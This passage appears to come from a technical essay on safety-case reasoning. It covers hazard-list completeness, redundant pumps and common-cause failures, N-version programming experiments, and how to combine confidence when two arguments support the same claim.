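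This support is not deductive, because following an accepted method does not guarantee a complete list, and competent teams have missed hazards before. So the step from hazards to safety can be deductive while its sideclaim rests on a judgement about people and methods. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and ask for confidence that no credible new information would change the decision, a demanding standard that falls short of certainty. To judge whether a hazard list meets this standard, a reviewer can ask which method the team used, how well it has worked on similar systems and who checked the result.

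When a system is new, a method's past success is weak evidence that the list is complete. A method that has worked for decades on aircraft hydraulics, for example, has no comparable record on a kind of machine that nobody has built before.

Some authors can borrow a list of topics from specialists. In a teaching example by Holloway, a teenager named Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The argument that Tim is a safe driver has four parts: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. Jon and his father would need accident statistics and research on the risk factors for young drivers to answer that, because they can't tell by thinking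 about Tim.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that experts develop this material separately, as a "theory of driving safety by young men". The father's argument would cite the theory, with sideclaims that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim. The theory might cover the same four topics, but people who know the field would have checked that those topics are enough. Barrett and colleagues suggest that industrial committees might standardise such theories, including the evidence, subclaims and sideclaims each requires.

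However, a theory of drivers is complete only for drivers. Tim's car may have bad brakes, and the route may be icy. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the car and the route could each have their own theory. Even then, the father would need a sideclaim that driver, car and route are all that matter.

An author can sometimes choose a list that is complete by logic, such as "before, during and after the journey", but still has to list what could go wrong during the journey and show that this second list is complete. Completeness also has to be shown when an author tries to refute every reason why a system might be unsafe, but not for an "or" between design options in a template, where one suitable option is enough.

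Wherever the list comes from, reviewers should look for omissions and record each suspected one as a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, and they want a systematic search for both. Some doubts will remain, and the author may accept one as a residual risk if its likelihood and worst consequences together are small enough. This works well for a doubt that someone can describe. For example, if a system tolerates two faults, engineers can estimate how often a third will occur during a mission and what it would do.

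"There may be a hazard we have not thought of" is different, because nobody can estimate the likelihood or worst consequence of an event they cannot describe. An author can still limit the damage from an unforeseen hazard, which is the purpose of the seven-day claim about AI models. That claim doesn't need a complete list of attacks, but it depends on monitoring that can recognise an attack nobody has seen before.

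## Systems with redundant parts

Engineers also guard against unforeseen failures by installing spare parts. Suppose a road tunnel under a river has two pumps, A and B, and either one can keep it dry alone. An author arguing that the tunnel will not flood seems justified in using "or", because the tunnel stays dry if pump A works or pump B works.

Bloomfield and colleagues discuss the same situation in general terms. Their system S has two redundant subsystems, A and B, and either one is enough for safety. They say it is wrong to reduce "S is safe" to "A is working correctly or B is working correctly" and then support that claim with a disjunctive decomposition, a block in which one true subclaim is enough. They give two reasons. First, an author could finish the case by arguing only about A, although nobody knows in advance whether A or B will be the one that works. Second, A and B may interfere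 with each other when both are working.

### "Always one" and "one always"

The claim "A works or B works" doesn't mention time, which makes it ambiguous. Suppose pump A is broken in March and pump B in September:

| | March | September | Rest of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | broken | works | works |
| Pump B | works | broken | works |
| At least one pump | works | works | works |

The tunnel always has a working pump, but neither pump always works. In logical notation, with ∀t for "at every time t", these are two different claims:

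always one: ∀t (A works at t ∨ B works at t)

one always: (∀t A works at t) ∨ (∀t B works at t)

"One always" implies "always one", but the table shows that the reverse does not hold. The second pump is there to provide "always one".

An author can only use a disjunctive block to establish "one always", because the author has to support one of the subclaims separately. The safety case covers the whole year, so "pump A works" has to mean that pump A works all year. The repair records show that neither pump worked all year, so both subclaims are false and the parent claim is unsupported, even though the tunnel always had a working pump.

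Weakening the subclaims doesn't help. Suppose each pump fails one time in 100 when it is needed. An author who argues only about pump A can show that the tunnel stays dry 99 times out of 100, but the argument gets no benefit from the second pump.

Arguing about pump A alone would be valid if the author could prove that A always works and keeps the tunnel dry whatever B does. Such a proof might be possible if A were, for example, a sloping drain with no moving parts. But then the case would need neither pump B nor the "or". Engineers usually install a second pump because they have no such proof for the first.

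### Proof by cases

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend replacing the "or" with an ordinary decomposition into three subclaims joined by "and": that both subsystems work, that only A works, and that only B works.

Read literally, these subclaims can never all be true. If both pumps work, neither works alone. The block would then be useless, since its parent claim would be unsupported no matter how good the pumps were. The subclaims make sense if each one describes a case in which the system has to be safe:

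- If both pumps work, the tunnel stays dry.
- If only pump A works, the tunnel stays dry.
- If only pump B works, the tunnel stays dry.

All three of these can be true at once, because each is about a different situation. Logicians call this kind of reasoning proof by cases. With two cases P and Q and a conclusion R, it has the form:

(P ∨ Q) ∧ (P ⊃ R) ∧ (Q ⊃ R) ⊃ R

If a traveller will take either the bus or the train, and either would get them there before noon, then they will arrive before noon whichever one they choose. But this conclusion depends on the premise P ∨ Q, that the traveller will take one of them and not stay at home.

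The three subclaims about the pumps lack this premise. They could all be true of a tunnel where both motors have burnt out and the water is rising, because none of them covers that case. A complete argument has to deal with four combinations:

| Pump A | Pump B | What the author must show |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The tunnel stays dry with both pumps available |
| works | fails | Pump A keeps the tunnel dry |
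| fails | works | Pump B keeps the tunnel dry |
| fails | fails | This does not happen when the tunnel needs a pump |

The last row is the missing premise that at least one pump works whenever the tunnel needs one. Bloomfield and colleagues do not list it with their three subclaims, but it could be the block's sideclaim, since it makes the list of cases complete. Rushby notes that splitting an aircraft claim into ground, air and transition needs a similar assumption, that there are no other modes. That assumption is fairly easy to defend, but the premise about the pumps needs evidence because two pumps can be broken at the same time.

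The argument still contains an "or", but it is now inside a single claim, "at every moment when the tunnel needs a pump, A works or B works". The author has to establish that claim as a whole, which takes evidence about both pumps and about whether they tend to fail together.

### Failures with a shared cause

Both pumps can fail at once, so the claim that at least one works needs a probability. Suppose again that each pump fails on one in 100 demands (occasions when the tunnel needs pumping). If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump failing makes the other no more likely to fail, both pumps fail on 1/100 × 1/100 of demands, or one in 10,000.

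But a power cut stops both pumps, and a flood that washes debris into one inlet may well block the other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a simple way to allow for this in a handbook for its risk analysts. The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those it suffers alone and those that disable the whole group. If Q is the chance that one pump fails on a demand and β is the share of its failures that are common to both pumps, then

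chance that both fail ≈ ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

The first term covers separate failures that coincide, and the second covers both parts failing from a shared cause. With Q = 0.01 and β = 10%, the result is 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081, or about one in 925. The pair is about eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if failures were independent.

| Share of failures common to both pumps | Demands on which both fail, per million | Roughly |
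|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 198 | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1 in 925 |

In the bottom row, 1,000 of the 1,081 double failures have a shared cause, so adding a third pump of the same kind would help little. All three pumps would fail together on one demand per million if failures were independent, but on about 1,001 per million with 10% shared failures. Giving the pumps separate power supplies would help more.

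The third-pump figure depends on the assumption that a shared cause disables every pump in the group. Most American nuclear plants now use more detailed models, in which a shared cause can disable, for instance, two pumps out of three. One of these has replaced the beta-factor model in plants' own analyses, but the NRC notes that both models have the same parameters when the group has only two pumps.

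Ten percent is only an illustration. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share from the operating records of American nuclear plants. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the estimate is about 1.1%, rising to about 3.5% for failures caused by the environment, such as debris, fire and abnormal temperatures. In the tunnel example, even a 1% share nearly doubles the number of double failures.

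A share this small is hard to measure. Ma and colleagues count an average of 32.8 shared-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001, across all types of component, but only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. The plants have presumably become safer in this respect, but analysts have fewer events to estimate the share from. Ma and colleagues call this one of the biggest challenges for future estimates.

Using two different kinds of pump can reduce shared failures but may not eliminate them. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, some emergency pumps in one set had electric motors and others had steam turbines, so a power cut would not stop them all. In 1998 pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump around its shaft. The NRC handbook cites this as evidence that similar parts inside different machines can fail from the same cause. An author who argues that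 two subsystems are different should therefore compare their parts as well as their overall design.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A second copy of a program gives little protection against a mistake in the program, since both copies contain it. Advocates of N-version programming therefore proposed having several people write different programs from the same specification. A voter compares the outputs and accepts the majority's answer. Early calculations of this method's reliability assumed that the programs failed independently.

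Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests before it entered the experiment.

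Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99% of the tests.

If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

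Different programmers could easily make some of the same mistakes independently. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a line. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs, so having both programs was no better than having one on those 37.

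The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so they cannot be blamed on one university's teaching. Experience did not prevent them either, since the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as others.

The 1,255 joint failures are a count over all 27 programs, but the tunnel has only two pumps. The average for a pair can be calculated from Knight and Leveson's data on how many programs failed each test. On average, a single program failed about 702 of the million tests, and a pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, a pair would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. So a second program helped a great deal, but far less than independence would imply.

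That comparison depends on the system using the correct answer whenever either program is right. When two programs disagree, there is no majority to settle the disagreement. Some systems can avoid the problem by stopping. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway installation in which the signals turn red whenever its two programs disagree. Since trains can wait at a red light, one correct program is enough to prevent a wrong green signal. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs some other safe response.

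The experiment has limits, most of which Knight and Leveson acknowledge. It concerned one problem, and the programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson's limited conclusion is still a good reason to ask for evidence of independence when someone multiplies two failure rates in a safety case, because the multiplication assumes it.

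For the most critical systems, testing cannot provide that evidence because no feasible test is long enough. The same problem rules out certifying an aircraft by testing alone. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is very high. They also find the informal arguments for independence too weak to let engineers assume it.

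Interest in the method has revived, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), because language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program. But if the same model writes all the versions, they may well contain the same mistakes, in which case they aren't independent.

### When working parts get in each other's way

Even if shared failures are rare, the three subclaims about what happens when one or both subsystems work still need support. This includes the seemingly obvious one, that the tunnel stays dry if both pumps work. Suppose the two pumps together draw more current than the power supply can provide. When both start, they trip the circuit breaker and stop, so the tunnel floods even though each pump passes every test on its own.

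Something similar happened to an experimental F-16 fighter in the 1980s. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes the joint test programme run by NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy. The aircraft had three flight-control computers that compared their outputs to detect failures, plus an analogue backup. The computers were not synchronised, so they read the sensors at slightly different moments.

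On the 44th flight, the pilot was flying at 170 knots with the rudder pedal fully pressed. The software was designed to phase out pedal commands at lower speeds. Sensor noise and the difference in timing gave the three computers airspeed readings that differed by about 3 knots, so each let through a different amount of the pilot's command. Their outputs diverged, and each computer classified the other two as failed.

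The analogue backup should then have taken over, but it did not. The designers had ruled out two simultaneous failures as impossible, and a further oversight in the software that managed the redundant computers prevented the automatic switch. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely with one computer in control.

No hardware had failed in this case, and the only hardware failure in 175 hours of flight tests was an electrical connector. Mackall also reports that the software had followed its specification, so testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem. The reliability requirements covered failed components but not false alarms about working ones. In the tunnel example, this would be like studying only what happens when a pump breaks.

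The project had some warning, because the system had reported failures in one computer at a time on earlier flights. The team knew that differences in timing might affect several computers at once and had accepted the risk. They could not have determined whether that decision was reasonable by calculating the chance that all three computers would break down, because the danger came from how working computers checked one another.

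The aircraft survived on one computer, which supports the subclaim that one is enough. But that subclaim also requires the working computer to be in control, as an incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London showed in February 2005. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), found that the outputs of the main fuel computer had failed. The aircraft stopped automatically moving fuel into the inner tanks that feed the engines. One engine ran down, and another began to lose power before the pilots opened valves that let it draw fuel from elsewhere. They diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines.

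The aircraft had a second fuel computer, but the faulty main one did not hand over control. The system put the computer with the higher health rating in charge, and the AAIB concluded that the second computer may have had the lower rating.

The aircraft also had a separate source of data for a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer disregarded it because its logic had determined that at least one of the two fuel computers was still functioning. That logic applied the "or" from the beginning of this section by treating one functioning computer as enough, even though neither was moving the fuel. To support the subclaim "if only B works, the system is safe", an author therefore needs evidence that B will take over when A fails.

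## Two arguments for the same claim

Safety engineers may support a claim with more than one argument, just as they install backup equipment, so that if one argument turns out to be faulty, another may still hold. They call the combination a diverse or multi-legged argument, and each argument in it a leg. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several kinds. In the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, one leg of an argument about the protection software relied on the quality of the development process, and the other on direct evaluation of the finished software. A British defence standard suggested combining a logical proof with statistical analysis of tests. Sometimes two teams analyse the same evidence without communicating.

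Bloomfield and Rushby use a smaller example in their December 2025 report. The parent claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that are disabled in operation. Engineers consider this code hazardous because a fault may make it run, with unpredictable results. One argument for the claim relies on testing. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. Any code that a test runs is reachable. The other argument relies on static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it.

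### The case for "or"

Joining subclaims with "or" is logically sound when each is enough by itself to establish the main claim, which seems to be true here. If the tests exercised every part of the program, it has no unreachable code, whatever the static analysis finds. The static analysis is also enough without the tests if it shows that every part can be reached.

This case also avoids the difficulty with the two pumps. Nobody could know in advance which pump would be working during a flood, but its author can finish the testing argument and check now whether it succeeds. "Or" also fits the usual reason for having a second argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby sum up as "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other".

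### Why Bloomfield and Rushby still use "and"

In their 2024 report on defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues object that "or" would let an author establish the parent claim by developing only one of the arguments. The static analysis could remain an empty box in the diagram, and a reviewer who distrusts the tests would have no other argument to rely on. The objection concerns the purpose of a second argument. It does not show that "or" is illogical, because if testing is enough, the claim is true even if nobody runs the static analysis.

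In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that each argument removes some concerns about the parent claim and leaves others. In their example, the tests fell slightly short of the intended coverage, so the engineers kept them and added static analysis. Testing alone was therefore not enough, so the two arguments cannot be joined by "or". A sideclaim addresses whether they are enough together.

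Whether the subclaims logically have to be joined by "and" depends on how they are worded. "Testing has established that there is no unreachable code" entails the parent claim by itself, while "The tests exercised 97% of the code" does not. Bloomfield and Rushby call the subclaims for testing and static analysis only "reachability claims", which could mean either kind. "And" is correct if they mean the weaker kind. If they mean the stronger kind, one subclaim would be logically enough, so requiring both needs a practical justification.

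One defence of "and" is that it keeps a successful argument from hiding a contrary finding. Suppose the static analysis succeeds, but the testers find a routine that can never run. Under "or", the static analysis would still establish the claim, whereas under "and" the claim is unsupported until someone explains why the analysis missed the routine. A careful reviewer would record the routine as a defeater in either case, but "and" doesn't rely on the reviewer remembering to. Bloomfield and Littlewood likewise treat a claim as rejected if either leg of the argument leads to its rejection. They compare this to a protection system with two channels, where one working channel is enough.

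### When a reviewer rejects one argument

A protection system in which either channel can shut down the plant will shut it down unnecessarily more often. Two-legged arguments have a similar drawback. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, point out that rejecting a true claim can have important economic consequences, although they study only the acceptance of false claims.

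Suppose a reviewer discovers that the engineers mistakenly measured test coverage on the source code instead of the executable program. The testing argument fails, but the static analysis is unaffected.

| Testing | Static analysis | Parent claim under "and" | Parent claim under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| unsupported | true | unsupported | true |
| true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
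| unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |

In the second row, the author would have done better to leave out the tests. The static analysis alone would have supported the claim, but joining it to a flawed argument with "and" leaves the claim unsupported. If the purpose of a second argument is to keep the claim supported when the first fails, "and" defeats that purpose, because the claim still loses its support whenever the first argument fails, as it would with no second argument.

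The author can respond by deleting the failed argument and stating that static analysis is enough by itself, which the reviewers then have to judge. If they agree, the claim is supported again. If they don't, static analysis was never a substitute for the tests, and an "or" would have hidden this. The best defence of "and" seems to be that it forces this decision, though it can mean reworking and reviewing part of the case late.

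Alternatively, the author could present only the static analysis from the start and keep the testing as commentary. Bloomfield and colleagues already do this in Clarissa with refuted defeaters, which stay in the case for future readers but no longer affect its logic. Flawed tests then couldn't undermine the claim, but commentary also adds no support for it, and reviewers have little reason to check it. If someone later refutes the static analysis, the author has to rely on a testing argument that may never have been properly reviewed. Commentary is therefore reasonable only if one argument is clearly enough to support the claim.

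Bloomfield and Rushby advocate a third approach but don't work it out. It relies on a separately justified theory for a particular combination of evidence, which someone would first have to develop. Experts know that certain kinds of testing detect certain classes of fault, and a theory might combine them with a method of static analysis that detects other classes. Each subclaim would then cover a different class of fault, and there would be no dispute about joining them with "and".

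### Alternative support as a type of its own

Other researchers avoid the choice by giving alternative arguments their own type. In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) distinguish arguments in which one failed premise defeats the whole inference from those in which it only weakens the support for the conclusion. Alternative arguments belong to the second group. For example, one argument that a person is healthy might cite fitness and a lack of symptoms, while another might cite the results of examinations by specialists. Each argument has its own strategy and its own warrant, which is the justification for moving from premises to conclusion, so a reviewer can reject one argument and leave the other intact.

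In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) classify arguments by what they cover. Their example is a system that must meet ten safety requirements. Engineers check it by testing and by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the system meets a requirement.

| Verified requirements | Tested requirements | Type |
|---|---|---|
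| 1–10 | 1–10 | alternative |
| 1–3 | 4–10 | disjoint |
| 1–4 | 4–10 | overlap |

They add a containment type for cases where one argument covers everything the other does. The table shows why you can't tell from the methods' names whether to use "and" or "or". Only in the top row could either method be enough on its own. In the middle row, a reviewer who rejects the verification has no evidence about requirements 1 to 3.

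Both groups let a reviewer leave part of a judgement undecided, but they differ on what to do when two alternative arguments conflict. Suppose a reviewer rates each argument 50% sufficient and 20% insufficient, with 30% undecided. Ayoub and colleagues combine the ratings with Dempster's rule, and Cyra and Górski with Yager's:

| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each argument | 50% | 20% | 30% |
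| Both, Dempster's rule | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| Both, Yager's rule | 55% | 16% | 29% |

The conflict between the ratings is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 20%. Dempster's rule discards this part and scales up the rest. Yager's rule adds it to the undecided part, which is safer because a disagreement between two arguments is hardly a reason to be surer of the conclusion. Cyra and Górski also adjusted their scales to match human judgements, but for alternative arguments they had usable questionnaires from only eight students. Such questionnaires can show how people combine arguments, but not whether they do it well.

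Bloomfield and Rushby object that such methods are meant to judge the logic of a case, the challenges to it and its strength all at once. In Assurance 2.0, a conflict between testing and static analysis would be a defeater, and it would have to be resolved before anyone calculated confidence.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses logical "and" and "or" to combine different claims, and a separate operation, fusion, to combine several sources of evidence about one claim. This distinction fits the unreachable code best, because two arguments that there is no unreachable code support the same claim and should be combined by fusion, whereas "or" is for cases such as two safety measures that can each control a hazard.

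Using "or" to combine two arguments for the same claim can overstate the belief in that claim. In the logic that Herd and colleagues use, eight observations in favour of a claim and none against give a belief of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, where the added 2 represents initial uncertainty. If two independent arguments each have eight such observations, fusion pools them and gives 16/(16 + 2) ≈ 0.89. If the arguments depend on each other, averaging fusion leaves the belief at 0.8. Treating them as separate claims joined by "or" would give 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.96.

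Fusion also meets the objection about losing an argument. In a worked example by Herd and colleagues, one of two arguments that a hazard is under control has no evidence yet. The other has a belief of 0.86, and the claim still gets a belief of 0.82, slightly lower because of doubt about the inference. Under "and" in Assurance 2.0, the claim would be unsupported. But fusion also lets an author leave one argument without evidence and face no penalty, which Bloomfield and colleagues wanted to prevent.

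### "And" for truth, a union for confidence

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby adopted a compromise. They still join the subclaims with "and" in the logical test, but then calculate confidence almost as if "or" joined the two arguments.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally worrying ways the program could contain unreachable code. An assessor who is 95% confident in the testing argument believes that it rules out 950 of them, leaving 50. Static analysis, at 90% confidence, rules out 900 of the 1,000. If it is just as effective on the 50 that testing missed, it rules out 45 of those. Five remain, so confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%.

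What counts is the union of the two sets, meaning everything that at least one argument rules out:

confidence in the parent claim = confidence in testing + confidence in static analysis − overlap

If the arguments are independent, the overlap is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the formula simplifies to a product of doubts:

doubt in the parent claim = doubt in testing × doubt in static analysis = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

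Multiplying the confidences, as for detection, revision and removal, would have given 85.5%, less than either argument alone. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) had already used a formula equivalent to the product of doubts in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*. They applied it to tests combined with formal verification, where confidences of 75% and 50% give a combined confidence of 87.5%.

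When the arguments are not independent, the result depends on how far they rule out the same things:

| Confidence in the two arguments | Greatest overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 49% and 49% | 49% | 74% | 98% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the bottom row to show that there is more room for error when confidence is low, which is true in percentage points. But a safety engineer cares about the doubt that remains, and in the top row it is 5% with the greatest overlap and 0.5% with independence, a tenfold difference. The bottom row is also unlikely to occur in a finished case, since reviewers would hardly accept a subclaim they thought was probably false.

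Using "and" for truth and a union for confidence is consistent, because "and" determines whether the case is ready for a calculation, while the union measures how much doubt the accepted arguments remove. But if reviewers reject the static analysis, the parent claim goes from 99.5% confidence to being unsupported, with no confidence figure, even though the testing argument alone would give 95%. The new method therefore does not resolve the earlier objection, and the author still has to remove the failed argument and justify relying on the other.

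### A sideclaim that lowers confidence too far

Bloomfield and Rushby next multiply the 99.5% by the confidence in the sideclaim that the two arguments are adequately diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, they get about 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

Testing alone gave 95%, so in this calculation adding a different kind of argument lowers confidence in the claim. An author could raise the figure by deleting the static analysis, unless confidence in the sideclaim was above about 95.5%. Doubt about whether a second argument is independent is a reason to give that argument less credit, but not to trust the tests less.

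The multiplication gives the case no credit at all for the 10% chance that the sideclaim is false. That is reasonable when the doubt is about unlisted hazards, but here the argument does contain the relevant information. Even if static analysis rules out nothing new, the tests still rule out what they did before. Bloomfield and Rushby derive this minimum themselves later in the report: whatever the overlap, confidence in the parent claim is at least the confidence in the stronger argument. If the 95% for testing holds whether or not the arguments are independent, the full calculation is:

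0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.05%

Multiplying would be right for a condition that both arguments need, such as that the engineers examined the version of the program they will install. If confidence in that condition were 90%, confidence from testing alone would fall to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Confidence from both arguments together would be 89.5%, so the static analysis would still help.

### What the two arguments share

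Independence is hard to justify for arguments, as it is for pumps and programs. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect doubt about one argument to raise doubt about the other. A team that finds its tests did not represent real use may well wonder whether it also misunderstood the requirements when it wrote the specification for the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite Henrion and Fischhoff's work on measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. Physicists overestimated the accuracy of these measurements for more than a century, even though they had many separate laboratories and colleagues eager to find mistakes.

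One of their calculations shows how much the shared doubts matter. Two statistical arguments each give 90% confidence if their assumptions are true. Each has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, in which case Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously give it no credit. One argument alone then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With two, the result depends on how often the assumptions of both are false:

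| Chance that the assumptions of both are false | Confidence with two arguments |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

In the top row, the assumptions are always false together, so the second argument adds nothing. In the bottom row, both assumptions are as likely to be false as they would be if they were independent. No row can exceed 90%, because the calculation treats the claim as no more likely when both arguments are sound than when only one is. If the claim were certain whenever both arguments are sound, independent assumptions would give 97.2%. The benefit of a second argument in this example therefore ranges from nothing to 16 percentage points, even though the evidence is the same throughout.

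Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian belief network to model a shared weakness in more detail. Their claim is that a safety system fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The testing argument rests on 4,602 tests with no failures, and the verification argument rests on a proof that the system meets its specification. The arguments are connected because an error in the specification may also make the test oracle wrong, which can then miss failures.

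The table gives the remaining doubt for four sets of made-up but fairly plausible beliefs. The last column gives the remaining doubt predicted by multiplying the doubts together.

| Verification alone | Testing alone | Both | Product of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| 18% | 14% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 23% | 20% | 19% | 4.6% |

In the top row, the second argument removes almost two thirds of the doubt, although multiplying the two doubts would have given a much larger reduction. In the bottom row, adding verification to testing removes only one point of doubt.

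Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a second argument does real harm. An imaginary expert is almost certain that the specification is correct but gives the system less than a 1% chance of being perfect. The expert's confidence in the claim changes as follows:

| | No verification | Successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

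Each argument raises confidence on its own. But once the tests have succeeded, a successful verification lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%.

The reason is that a successful proof makes this expert more suspicious of the specification. In the model, a proof against a correct specification almost never succeeds unless the system is perfect. The model also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. Out of 100,000 systems that match the expert's beliefs, about 970 are perfect and have a correct specification, and about 850 of those pass verification. About 34 have a wrong specification, and all of them pass. So nearly 4% of the systems that pass have a wrong specification, compared with 0.03% of all the systems. The expert has little faith in a system built to a wrong specification, and testing cannot remove the suspicion because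 the oracle is probably wrong too.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would run into the problem. They found no example of the reverse, in which successful tests lower confidence after a successful verification. But their case shows a limit of the rule that two arguments together are at least as strong as the stronger one alone. The rule assumes that the result of one argument does not change how much the other should be trusted. Before relying on it, an author should identify what the two arguments share, such as a specification, and ask whether both could succeed because that shared part is wrong.

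## Templates, where "or" is sound

A template may contain several arguments for one claim, but each system that uses the template needs only one of them. Bloomfield and colleagues know of no other situation in which a supporting argument should join its subclaims with "or". Outside templates, authors who support a claim with two arguments intend to use both.

Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Patterns* that writers reuse the same approaches from one safety case to the next, especially within a well-defined field. Writing a shared argument once, as a template, saves work, but the systems it covers differ in some ways. One design may satisfy a claim P because Q is true of it, and another because R is. The template therefore joins the two branches with "or", and whoever writes a safety case develops only the branch that fits the system.

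### One argument for many lights

Bloomfield and colleagues return to their newly installed electric light. To refute the doubt that its bulb may soon wear out, they want to establish that the bulb has a long life. The bulb has to be new but "burned in", meaning that it has already run long enough for early faults to show up. It also has to be either an LED or rated on its label for 10,000 hours.

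Suppose a firm installs lights in many buildings and wants to write this argument only once:

1. The firm's engineers write the template. Under the claim "the bulb has a long life" they put two branches, "the bulb is an LED" and "the bulb has a 10,000-hour label", and they justify the step from each branch to the claim.
2. An electrician fixes the design for one stairwell by fitting an LED.
3. The author of the case for that stairwell selects the LED branch and adds evidence that the bulb is an LED.
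4. The author discards the label branch.
5. Reviewers assess what is left, which is an ordinary argument about an LED.

Once the label branch is gone, the claim has a single subclaim, so "and" and "or" give the same result. The parent claim is true if that subclaim is true. The finished case therefore does not depend on an "or". Bloomfield and colleagues leave the unused branch in their diagram, but deleting it would not change the assessment.

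In their two-page summary, Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case either to expand a template in place, like a macro, or to refer to it, like a subroutine. If the case refers to the template, the "or" stays in the firm's library, and the case's author should state which branch applies.

The objection to "or" for the two tunnel pumps doesn't apply here, because the electrician knows which bulb is in the socket.

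### Missing options and bad options

The firm's engineers may have forgotten some other long-lasting kind of bulb, such as a compact fluorescent. In a decomposition joined by "and", an omission like this can be disastrous, as with the refrigerator that the laboratory's safety officer overlooked. In the template, everything is still true, and the only consequence is that a customer with a fluorescent bulb can't use the argument.

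The reason is the equivalence that made "or" unsuitable for the test process:

(LED ∨ label) ⊃ long life ≡ (LED ⊃ long life) ∧ (label ⊃ long life)

Each branch has to imply the claim on its own, so removing or forgetting one leaves the other intact. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues say that the disjunctive step in a template needs no sideclaim. The formula also requires the engineers who write the template to justify both implications, although each user relies on only one.

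The danger in a template is an option that doesn't belong there:

| Mistake in the list | Subclaims joined by "and" | Options joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | The step may be unsound | The template fits fewer systems |
| Something doesn't belong | The author does unnecessary work | The template may be unsound |

Suppose the firm defines a long life as five years. A bulb that lasts 10,000 hours will burn for about nine years at three hours a day, but for only 14 months in a stairwell lit day and night. The label branch therefore does not imply the claim for such stairwells. The mistake does no harm as long as every customer chooses LEDs, and people have little reason to notice it. But someone who fits a labelled bulb in such a stairwell can follow the template correctly and reach a false conclusion. Reviewers of a template should therefore test every branch, including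 those that nobody has used yet.

### What the case must still show

After selecting the LED branch, the author still needs evidence of what the electrician fitted, such as a photograph of the bulb or an inspection record. An order for LEDs is weaker evidence, because the supplier may have sent something else.

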